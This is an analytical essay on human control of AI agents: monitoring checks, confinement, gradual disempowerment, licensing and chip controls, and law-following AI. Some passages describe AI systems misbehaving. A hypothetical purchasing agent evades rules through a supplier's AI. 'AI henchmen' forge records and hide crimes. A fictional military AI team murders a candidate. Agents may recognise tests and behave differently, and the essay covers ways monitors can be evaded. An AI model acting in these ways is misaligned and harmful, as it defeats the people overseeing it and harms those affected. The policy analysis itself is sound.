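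The director therefore needs evidence from elsewhere. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists an independent basis for judgement as one requirement for oversight. She could ask the wards how often they have run short, and give the decision to someone who doesn't deal with the agent.

Anthropic uses a similar precaution in the automated check that can replace human approval in Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checking program sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. The precaution has a drawback in the hospital, because the agent's explanation may be true and the director may need to hear it.

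Permission lists also tend to grow without manipulation. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Stix and colleagues expect the same to happen on a larger scale, and they doubt that restrictions of this kind will hold in the long run. They expect even organisations that start carefully to grant more permissions over time, because more capable systems can earn more with those permissions and competitors will be granting them too. The hospital could slow the process by making every added permission lapse after 90 days unless somebody makes a fresh case for it.

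### Advice from a confined mind

A system with almost no permissions can still influence people if they listen to it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) makes this point against the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that within some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. He concludes that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

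His argument assumes that the masters act on the advice, that they cannot check it well enough, and that they deal with the prisoner for long enough. It also assumes that the prisoner wants to leave. A human prisoner would, but an AI might not, depending on how strongly it pursues instrumental goals.

The masters could ignore all advice, but then they would have no reason to keep the prisoner. A more sensible rule would be to refuse any advice about the house, the locks or the guards. This doesn't fully protect them, because the advice that frees the prisoner may be about something else. For example, the purchasing agent might recommend a new stock system that saves £200,000 a year but also connects the agent to more of the hospital's network.

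The hospital has to check the advice for side effects as well as checking that it works, because the stock system may save exactly what the agent promised and still have side effects. This is sometimes easy. A ranked list of glove prices has few side effects, and an engineer much less clever than the agent can ask what the new stock system connects to. It is far harder with a long computer program or a plan for reorganising the hospital, because nobody can fully trace the effects.

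Thinking faster gives the prisoner more time to plan but no more information about the masters, which comes only from what they send. At a million to one, a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters. In five of the prisoner's years, they would barely have time to read a long letter, let alone act on it. If they take an hour to reply, the prisoner waits 114 years. Masters who exchanged a few short messages and then ended the experiment would give the prisoner little to work with.

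Few organisations would use a valuable AI so sparingly. The purchasing agent deals with the hospital's staff every day for years, and a popular AI model advises millions of people. So Vinge's assumption about time probably holds for most commercial systems, though designers could make it false.

Vinge called a fast but otherwise human-like mind "weak superhumanity", and thought that considering minds of a higher kind was a better way to predict the future. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would reach any human insight. By the same reasoning, people might never see the dangers in advice from a mind far above the human level, however long they studied it. This is a strong argument against taking open-ended advice from such a mind, but a much weaker one against using a system that gives narrow answers people can check. Confinement may therefore be practical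 for some uses and not for others.

### Losing control by small steps

Vinge's prisoner has a plan, but people could also lose control without anybody planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that even incremental AI development, without a hostile AI, could erode human influence over society's main institutions until the loss became an existential catastrophe. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's cooperation. Workers can refuse to work for an employer, and taxpayers and officials can refuse to cooperate with a government. They lose that leverage as AI takes over their work.

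In the hospital, the process might begin when the director raises the spending limit because the agent has a good record. Two buyers retire and she doesn't replace them. Other hospitals do the same, so the local college closes its course in medical purchasing. Some years later the regulator can't find anyone who understands purchasing, and begins to accept inspection reports that AI systems write and check. People approved every change, mostly for good reasons, and nobody broke a rule. Yet the hospital has lost control over what it buys, which is one of the harms the regime was supposed to prevent. The manager, the auditor and the regulator all relied on the same supply of human expertise, so losing it is also a common-cause failure.

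*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. The assumption needs defending, because people losing their jobs and influence might vote, strike or sue, and so slow the process down. The hospital's case suggests why they might not act in time. Each step is small and saves money, and most of the people it affects don't work in purchasing.

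Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment, because people may delegate a great deal and still be able to replace the system or revise the arrangement. The test is whether they could take the work back in practice. By that test, the hospital lost control when it could no longer have rebuilt its purchasing office before supplies ran out, though nobody would have noticed that day. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" for this reason.

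### Control without approving every act

People can keep effective control without approving every order. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) observes that agents take many small, low-stakes actions whose combined effects may be severe. Reviewing all of them would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so people must do much of their oversight beforehand, by setting limits. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise recommend limited permissions, automated monitoring and tested procedures for responding to trouble.

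Some companies already reserve human attention for the actions that need it most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

Automated checks can also be more reliable than tired people. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer. In Anthropic's separate test on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

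Suppose a check on hospital orders performed equally well, and 20 of the agent's 10,000 daily requests were harmful. A tired manager who refused 5% of harmful requests would stop one of them. The automated check would stop about 18, and about 40 harmless ones. If it sent everything it blocked to the manager, she would have about 58 requests to review, which would take just under two hours at two minutes each.

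Anthropic's other results are less impressive. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking program had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The tests mostly involved mistakes and overeagerness, and an agent deliberately trying to evade the check might succeed more often. Monitoring may also become less dependable, since the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible are weakening.

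Limited permissions partly compensate for this, because they don't depend on anyone recognising a harmful order. But the monthly spending limit doesn't cap the harm to patients, so orders for unfamiliar medical products should still go to the manager.

People seem to give more thought to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to run commands. Users may reject many plans because they are clumsy rather than dangerous, but they are evidently reading them. The hospital could ask its manager to approve a monthly purchasing plan and leave routine orders within that plan to the automated check.

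An automated check compares orders with the agent's permissions. Unless somebody designs it to do more, it won't detect that those permissions have grown too wide or that the hospital can no longer do without the agent. The director and the manager have to judge both themselves, but they can do so four times a year, using the results of the latest drill.

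## Power over those who build and run AI

The director's quarterly review restrains only the hospital's own agent. Another organisation could run a far more dangerous system with no controls, and nothing in the hospital's regime would stop it. Preventing that takes public law, which restrains the people who build and run AI as well as the machines. Some critics think that the power this would give a few officials and companies may be a greater danger than the one it is meant to prevent. Their centralisation argument has four premises:

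1. A comprehensive regime must reach every dangerous AI system.
2. Reaching them all requires licences for developers, inspections, and control of computing hardware.
3. Whoever runs these controls gains great power.
4. People with such power tend to abuse it or make it permanent.

If all four are true, a regime that kept AI under human control might do so by giving a few people control over most others.

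Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) makes the fullest case that strict controls on AI concentrate power. Howard argues that an advanced model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that such a tool will never do harm. A regulator that insists on a guarantee must therefore deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The few people with full access can retrain the model, study it and use it to build its successor, so their lead grows. Everyone who wants power then has a strong reason to steal a copy, pay for a model of their own, or rise to the top of a licensed company or the agency that grants the licences. Howard thinks the licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world. He also expects the controls to spread to personal computers, because people could pool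 their gaming machines over the internet to train a model. Judging by history, he argues, only violence is likely to dislodge a small group that is so far ahead, and even violence may fail if the group has enough surveillance.

Howard believes that controls cannot stop models from spreading, and that controls would reserve the models' power for a few. Both could be partly true if criminals, governments and rich companies obtained copies while law-abiding people went without. But the more widely copies spread, the smaller the gap in power becomes, so the spread of models and the concentration of power cannot both be at their worst.

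Later events have weakened parts of his case. He wanted governments to regulate the use of AI but not its development, arguing that a model cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would have come too late. He also saw no hurry, citing a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. After three years of very fast progress, that forecast is a poor basis for policy. His warning about concentrated power doesn't depend on the forecast, and faster progress makes it more urgent.

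### Whether the regime must reach every system

If one uncontrolled system could cause an irreversible catastrophe, a regime that covers 99 of 100 such systems may still fail completely. Partial coverage might be enough if defenders could contain the damage from one system.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) rejects comprehensive control as a goal because he thinks AI spreads too fast for anyone to control all of its development. He would settle for "a modicum of order" and concentrate on the few companies that build the most advanced models. A government can watch so few companies without becoming much larger, and it learns early about abilities that many other people will soon have. Ball would regulate the companies themselves rather than set a fixed threshold for models, because a threshold that catches only the most advanced models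 today will catch ordinary ones in a few years, including those of small firms that cannot afford to comply.

A preview gives people time to prepare, but it doesn't restrain whoever builds the same thing later and more cheaply. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan therefore put more weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they suggest paying people who report software flaws, helping hospitals and schools test their security, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures protect what an attacker needs or wants to damage, so they work no matter which AI the attacker uses. A hospital that inspects the gloves in every delivery, for example, is protected against bad gloves from anybody's purchasing agent.

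By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had made resilience the centre of their position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so any defence that depends on keeping them scarce will fail. They want a broad set of defences and describe resilience as the most neglected.

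Resilience is the most promising way to avoid the centralisation argument, because a society that can absorb the harm doesn't have to find every system. It works best against people who misuse AI in ways that defenders have foreseen, and is much weaker against a system that finds an unguarded route or against harm that leaves no chance to recover. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience needs many agencies and organisations to act together, which the US federal government has not been good at. That partly explains why politicians prefer to restrict a few AI companies.

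### Whether control must extend to ordinary computers

A licence is permission that a developer must obtain before training or releasing a model. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell consider a licensing system modelled on the approval of medicines. The developer would run required tests, and the government would decide whether to grant the licence. They see several reasons to think a simple copy of this system would suit frontier AI badly.

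Licences restrain only developers who apply for them. To find the others, a government can track the specialised chips that advanced models need. The most detailed recent plan for doing so is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who defends the plan in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, lists its main controls:

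- Chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips register with the government and accept inspections.
- Customers need further permission to resell chips.
- Data centres that train AI publish basic information, such as the size of their training runs, and must be able to prove which code they are running.
- The chips eventually contain software that lets either the United States or China halt them.
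- After 2030, the two countries stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Alexander's main reply to the critics is that none of this affects personal computers. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device doesn't contain one. Ordinary chips are also a poor substitute. According to Plan A, training one frontier model would take linking together 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, and nobody could arrange that in secret. Even a hostile essay, *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, concedes that controls on AI and hardware companies at least leave normal users alone.

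Alexander compares the plan with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and pharmacists record each sale in a database. Doctors and patients find this very annoying, and it sometimes causes shortages, but a month's supply still costs about $14 and few people feel they live in a police state. Alexander expects Plan A to make chips a few percent more expensive and to move the chip industry from an average level of regulation to one of the highest.

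Alexander also mentions cocaine, whose prohibition led to unannounced police raids, street searches and violent cartels. Xanax is probably different because it has a few legal makers with a business to lose, while cocaine has many eager buyers and no legal supply. AI chips are currently much more like Xanax. Copies of an open-weight model are more like cocaine, since people can pass them on at almost no cost, and Plan A sensibly does not try to hunt down existing copies.

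Other defenders of chip control point to nuclear material, which governments have tracked for decades. Critics reply that computing is used far more widely. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can follow it to the power station without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips are useful for many kinds of work, and nobody knows a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses while leaving the rest private. Several of Alexander's readers added that AI and computer graphics rely on much the same mathematics, so if regulators draw a line, manufacturers will sell the most powerful chip that falls just below it. Developers will then train models on that chip, and regulators will have to move the line. Other readers answered that AI chips are already quite distinct from gaming chips, and that laws draw arbitrary lines all the time.

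The line is also likely to move because training is getting cheaper, an objection Kapoor and Narayanan made in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years. Ball expects the cost to fall much faster, by about tenfold a year, which would bring it down to $100,000 in three years. A government can inspect every company able to spend $100 million on a model, but not everyone who has $100,000. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most, and only with increasingly draconian surveillance.

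Plan A partly accepts this. Governments might have to cap consumer hardware production, or make manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI, if production seemed likely to reach about twice its present level. Alexander expects it to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Some of his readers found that prospect more alarming than the registration of data centres, because they want to decide what their own computers may do. Alexander is right that chip control need not restrict laptops for now, but it may have to later.

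### Who would hold the power

Licensing would give officials power over developers, and licensed developers power over everyone else. Kapoor and Narayanan stress the second effect. If only a handful of companies may build advanced models, one security flaw can affect thousands of products, and one program may reject the same job applicant at every employer that uses it. Those companies would also have great influence over which opinions people encounter and over the regulators. Kapoor and Narayanan see the industry's lobbying for licences as a sign of this, though a rule that suits large companies may still be a good one.

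Concentration among AI developers would also damage layered control. If licensing left only one developer in business, the hospital could no longer use another developer's AI to check its purchasing agent, and every hospital in the country would be exposed to the same common-cause failure.

Surveillance is a more direct source of power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, points out that the plan would move nearly all AI work into data centres where governments could physically read it. Plan A does reserve some computing power for consumer conversations that nobody stores, but caps this at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. A further 100 million could run with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and 100 billion with none. If all three allowances were fully used, about one millionth of the computing power would carry the full guarantee. The critique adds that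 most businesses and political campaigns would by then depend on AI, so officials who could read its work could read almost anything important.

Alexander replies that people already accept a lot of surveillance. Banks monitor ordinary payments, and OpenAI staff once debated whether to tell the police about a user's violent conversations. In January 2026, he writes, the Trump administration required chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and certify the security of their premises, and hardly anyone noticed. This is a fair answer to anyone who compares Plan A with perfect privacy, but it doesn't show that more surveillance would be harmless. Several of his readers said they also objected to existing surveillance.

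Alexander's better reply is that power will also concentrate without regulation. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* observes that the leading group of AI companies has hardly changed in two years, and that Microsoft, Amazon and Google back two of the newer ones. If one company wins the race, Alexander expects it to capture much of what people now earn by working, and then to merge with its government or fight it for control. Plan A is meant to prevent this. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator. Companies would have to publish their research so that others could catch up. The planners hope that by 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

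A government can adopt the parts of a plan that give it power and drop the parts that limit it. Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models without making companies publish their research. A commenter on the critique argued more generally that for any plan that avoids concentrating power, there is an otherwise identical plan that concentrates power in those who carry it out, and that they have every reason to choose that one.

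A member of the Plan A team answered that the same is true of every other proposed plan, and that surveillance would probably be worse under most of them. He added that Plan A would still work reasonably well if it didn't ban open-weight models and allowed far more private computing. If the plan can work without its most dangerous powers, governments shouldn't start with them.

### Whether the power would last

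Critics of strict AI controls argue that drastic measures to prevent a catastrophe can cause one themselves. They say supporters sometimes leave out this risk by presenting a choice between a large risk of catastrophe and a short delay in enjoying the benefits of AI. In their view, whoever controlled the world's supply of computing power would hold an extremely valuable resource and harsh means of enforcing that control. Where democracy was already weakening, a leader might use both to stay in power permanently. Such a tyranny could be as irreversible as extinction, and possibly worse, because it could involve vast suffering.

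The critics are right to count both risks, but the calculation should also include the risk of tyranny without controls. Suppose that without controls there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 5% chance of a permanent tyranny, perhaps under the company that wins the race. Suppose that the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen. If controls cut the chance of catastrophe to 4% but raise the chance of tyranny to 8%, the total risk falls from 15% to 12%, and the controls are worthwhile. If they instead raise the chance of tyranny to 14%, the total rises to 18%. Nobody knows the real figures, so people who accept this reasoning can still disagree about whether to adopt the controls.

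Governments have given up such powers in some cases and kept them in others. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software, proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that court rulings and executive action eventually rolled these restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They contrast this with dynamite, which terrorists used widely after its invention. The federal surveillance that followed in response became a lasting part of American government.

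Governments therefore do not always keep such powers, but the dynamite case shows that they sometimes do. The encryption controls ended because courts were independent and companies could lobby against the controls. A government that used its control of AI to weaken the courts and companies might not face the same resistance, especially if it could also command the most capable AI. If even a small chance of evasion is unacceptable because an AI catastrophe would be irreversible, then even a small chance of a tyranny that nobody could remove is unacceptable for the same reason.

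### The laws of late 2026

Existing American laws are far from the regime the critics fear. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost them up to $1 million. Neither law requires a developer to get a licence to train or release a model, and neither controls chips.

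The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid any person or organisation to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. Companies that broke the ban could be dissolved, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment once the pause ended, and that the bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

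| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Proposed ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims to reach every dangerous system | No, mainly large developers | No, only large developers | Yes, and seeks agreements with other countries |
| Uses licences or hardware control | No | Registration, but no licence | Federal approval and export controls |
| Gives its operator great power | No | No | Yes |
| Would be hard to reverse | No | No | Permanent on paper, though a later Congress could repeal it |

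The sponsors' summary doesn't mention registering chips inside the United States, so the bill only partly meets the hardware premise. A separate bill that Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) comes closer, since it would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

Much of the power in the proposed ban comes from its definitions. It covers any AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, systems already in use have the traits the bill would ban. If so, the new agency would have to decide which existing products were illegal, and its expert board could only advise it. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence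 Act*, supports an AI agency and perhaps a temporary pause, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

Governments can also exercise power over AI without a licensing law. Alexander reports that the US government temporarily banned the model Claude Fable because people might use it for hacking or terrorism, and let it return once Anthropic had promised more safeguards. He writes that other companies now "voluntarily" hold models back until they have satisfied officials. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are most suspicious of measures that bypass normal lawmaking, raise a similar worry about the government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. A licensing law with published criteria and a right of appeal could give officials less arbitrary power than these informal arrangements do, even though it would look like a larger intervention.

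### The dilemma of reach

Widening a control regime leaves fewer places where people and AI systems can act outside it, but gives more power to whoever runs it. At present this trade-off is fairly easy to manage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, write that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that their owners could declare. Verifying what happens in these data centres would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new one. Governments could therefore cover nearly all of this computing power without inspecting private homes.

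The undeclared 1% of computing power matters more as methods improve. Ball estimates that AI algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year, a fivefold gain. At that rate, a project that somehow gathered all of the undeclared 1% could, in about three years, train a system that would today require all of the world's AI computing power. The declared projects would still be ahead if they had kept improving. But if the regime had held them at a ceiling, the hidden project could catch up, and Plan A's requirement to publish research would help it.

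Governments could respond by controlling more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting training, tracking chips, and prohibiting research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The research ban would slow the improvement in methods, but officials would decide which ideas scientists may pursue. Governments could instead leave the gap open and spend the three years on resilience, accepting that some dangerous systems will run unmonitored.

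The hospital's regulator faces a small version of the same choice. The purchasing agent evaded the hospital's rules by asking a supplier's AI to deal with an unapproved manufacturer. The regulator could extend its rules to all forty suppliers, but the suppliers' agents could then use a wholesaler in the same way. If the regulator kept extending its rules, it would eventually close most of these routes, but by then it would have a say in almost everything anybody sells to a hospital.

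## Power through an obedient AI

A regime that reached every supplier could still leave the hospital's director free to misuse her own AI purchasing agent. Suppose the agent never evades a constraint and does exactly what she tells it. If she wants to buy uncertified gloves from her brother's company and keep part of the price, she can have the agent forge the records and tell nobody. Without the agent, she would have needed a human buyer to forge them, who might have refused or reported her.

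Perfect control over an AI protects people from the AI but not from whoever it obeys. This problem is much larger when the AI obeys a government.

### Why rulers need people who can refuse

No ruler can arrest opponents, collect taxes and guard buildings alone. On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers acted slowly, and one commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out of the building. The 190 members who got inside voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited citizens who had resisted and soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

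Refusing an order often fails to stop it. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government imprisoned him and found other officers to lead them. A single refusal achieves little if a replacement is easy to find, but a ruler takes a large risk just by asking if he doesn't know how many people will refuse or who will reveal the plan.

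Suppose a plot needs 50 officials, each with an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is 92%. If AI does the work of 45 of them and never exposes the plot, the chance falls to 23%.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, call this dependence on a diverse and imperfectly loyal workforce a significant safeguard against tyranny. They add that ordinary workers contribute to this safeguard, because resistance in the wider economy makes a coup less profitable. Human officials also fear prosecution and lawsuits, which an AI official may not itself fear.

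Copies of one model share the same scruples, so they would also tend to obey or refuse together. That is disastrous if the model obeys everything. But if it reliably refuses illegal orders, a ruler cannot get around the first refusal by asking another copy, as the Chinese government got around General Xu by finding other officers. AI officials could therefore be a better or worse safeguard than human ones, depending on how developers build them.

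### Loyal agents and AI henchmen

O'Keefe and colleagues call an AI agent loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and follows her instructions. A loyal agent can be a law-following AI, which serves its principal only within the law and refuses illegal orders. It can also be an AI henchman, which considers the law only because breaking it could cause trouble for its principal, and breaks it whenever doing so serves her interests overall.

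An AI henchman would obey many laws most of the time, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because he could lose the whole shipment in a traffic stop. It would differ from a law-abiding AI when nobody was likely to notice a violation.

| The director's order | Law-following agent | AI henchman |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cheaper supplier of certified gloves | Obeys | Obeys |
| Forge a certificate just before an inspection | Refuses | Refuses, because the risk is too high |
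| Forge a certificate that nobody will check | Refuses | Obeys |
| Cut a drug stock to a level that is legal but unwise | Obeys, unless it has other limits | Obeys |

AI henchmen would have advantages over human accomplices. They would have no selfish reason to betray their principal for a lighter sentence, their owners may be able to erase their memories, and they would lack the impulsiveness that gets many criminals caught. They might even hide their crimes from the principal so that she could truthfully deny knowing about them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect considerable demand for them unless the law intervenes, partly because many ordinary people wouldn't mind an agent that broke the law in small ways for them.

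One of the two fictional examples is set in 2032. President Palmer is losing an election to Senator Stephens, but polls show her doing much better against his running mate. The armed forces use teams of AI agents for cyber operations, and AI advisers can pass the president's orders directly to these teams. Palmer secretly orders one team to kill Stephens. It takes control of his self-driving campaign bus, steers it off a bridge, killing everyone on board, and makes the attack look like the work of foreign hackers. A human team might have done the same, but Palmer would have had to trust every member not to refuse or reveal the plan.

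Employees and other human agents have no duty to obey unlawful instructions, and soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president. As a remedy, O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose similar duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights, and to require developers to design agents that comply.

They doubt that punishing people afterwards would be enough, especially in government. In one example, a prison warden takes offence at a prisoner and forges a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging his sight. The prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI warden forges the note, he may have nobody to sue, because American civil rights law doesn't count the AI as a person who can be sued, the state may be immune, and the medical staff were deceived.

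O'Keefe and colleagues would require evidence that an AI agent follows the law before anyone may use it for sensitive government work. A legislature could also declare an agent's official acts void unless the agent had passed a test of whether it follows the law, which would give officials a reason to run the test.

A test may not tell the two agents in the table apart if they recognise it as a test, since both refuse to forge a certificate when an inspection is due. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods give no strong guarantee of obedience to the law. Even a successful design protects people only while the ruler can't retrain the model or replace it with a henchman.

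### When the law is unjust, unclear or new

The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a crime to help people escape from slavery. A law-following AI working for a railway would have refused to help people who were escaping, and one working for a federal marshal would have hunted them. Many of the people from that period who now seem most admirable broke the law.

O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to foundations such as the constitution and the core of criminal law. They don't ask for perfect obedience to every law, and think some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop. They also leave room for an AI to reason morally, so it could refuse some lawful orders as well as illegal ones. The marshal's AI could then decline to hunt anyone. But somebody must decide which moral objections an AI may act on, and each added ground for refusal transfers some power from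 the principal to whoever chose that ground.

When the law is disputed, an AI could follow its own best reading, but a novel reading shared by millions of copies might disrupt the legal order. It could instead predict what a court would decide. That ties it to a human authority, but many rules that bind a government never come before a court. The prediction would also have to exclude some facts. If Palmer's agents expected her to bribe the judge or pardon everyone involved, they might correctly predict that no court would convict them, although the killing would still be murder.

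AI systems that followed the courts would also make judges more powerful. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single trial judge whose ruling changes the behaviour of every law-following AI at once, and suggest that randomly chosen panels might decide such cases. A president might object that he has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. If his AI agents accepted all his interpretations, he could make almost any order lawful by saying that it was, but if they accepted none, software would be overruling an elected official on questions where he might be right.

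Emergencies leave less time to settle such disputes. South Korea's constitution allows martial law in some emergencies, so Yoon's declaration of it was not automatically illegal. The court took until April to rule on the declaration, but the soldiers had to decide that night whether to obey. Designers could tell an AI in that position to obey orders of doubtful legality only if parliament and the courts could still review them. The AI could guard a power station, for example, but not keep lawmakers out of parliament. This would stop some coups without hindering the response to a real emergency much, though a ruler could still do much harm without closing parliament.

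A patient ruler can get around a law-following AI by changing the law first. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. A law-following AI that accepted the act would have treated much of what followed as lawful. It might have rejected the act because the government had arrested or excluded the Communist deputies and stormtroopers had intimidated others, but then it would have been deciding for itself whether the legislature was legitimate.

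O'Keefe and colleagues defend law as a standard for AI largely because laws in a republic have to win broad public support and survive review by independent courts. Their argument is weakest where a ruler has already captured the legislature and courts. Elsewhere, a law-following AI can make a ruler's task harder, because he has to capture both before he can use the AI against his opponents. This gives people time to resist, though they may not do so.

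### Perfect enforcement

Police and regulators have never had enough staff to catch everyone who breaks the law. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers what would happen if AI agents had no such limit. Under "perfect enforcement", the agents would discover and punish even the most minor breaches.

Full enforcement would be welcome for some laws. Most people would want every murder solved, and catching more tax evaders would reduce the burden on honest taxpayers. Partial enforcement can also be unfair, because officials choose whom to pursue. Lawmakers could soften the change by reducing penalties, many of which they set on the assumption that most offenders escape. If the police now catch one speeding driver in twenty, a £5 fine with certain detection would cost speeding drivers as much on average as a £100 fine does today.

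Kolt's main concern is unjust law. He warns that perfect enforcement could end civil disobedience and could punish people who want to challenge a law before they can make their case in court. English law on homosexuality shows what might be lost. In the 1950s, sex between men was a crime even in private. The Wolfenden committee, which the government had asked to review the law, heard from three gay men. One, Peter Wildeblood, had been to prison. The others, a museum director and an eye surgeon, had kept their careers and gave evidence under pseudonyms. The committee recommended reform in 1957, and Parliament changed the law for England and Wales ten years later. If the police had detected every offence, the committee would have struggled to find respected men who could show from their own lives that the law was unnecessary.

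Perfect enforcement might also speed up reform. If every speeding driver got a fine, voters would probably demand higher speed limits. This works for laws that most people break, but much less well for laws that burden an unpopular minority, because the majority never faces the penalty.

Law-following AI need not lead to perfect enforcement, because an agent can refuse to commit a crime itself without spying on anyone else. The purchasing agent could refuse to forge certificates but ignore the nurse who takes home a box of plasters. O'Keefe and colleagues expect such agents to reduce surveillance, since a government would have less reason to investigate AI systems it trusted to obey the law. A government could still use the same agents to watch its citizens if its laws allowed it.

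Whoever controls the enforcing agents would also gain power by choosing when not to use them. Kolt mentions that companies might direct their agents to enforce some laws and ignore others for business reasons, and that authoritarian governments might use agents to suppress dissent. A ruler could enforce every minor rule against his opponents and none against his friends. This would be neither perfect enforcement nor the rule of law, even if each penalty were legal.

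### Whether better control helps tyrants

Some critics argue that AI safety research may be making tyranny easier. When researchers call an AI safe, they often mean that people can control it, and the critics ask which people. Past dictators could never be sure of their subordinates' loyalty. Their informants lied or changed sides, their officials were slow, and no dictator could follow everything that mattered. A fully controllable AI could remove all these weaknesses. It would also be easier to sell, so safety research might bring more powerful systems sooner. Some critics would therefore keep safety discoveries secret, or slow AI development instead of trying to make it safer.

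An uncontrolled AI is a poor protection for liberty, however. General Xu refused to use force against protesters. A powerful AI with aims of its own might also disobey a dictator, but it might disobey an elected parliament for the same reasons, and it could end up with the power the dictator failed to get. If several uncontrolled AI systems shared that power, it would be less concentrated, but people still wouldn't have it.

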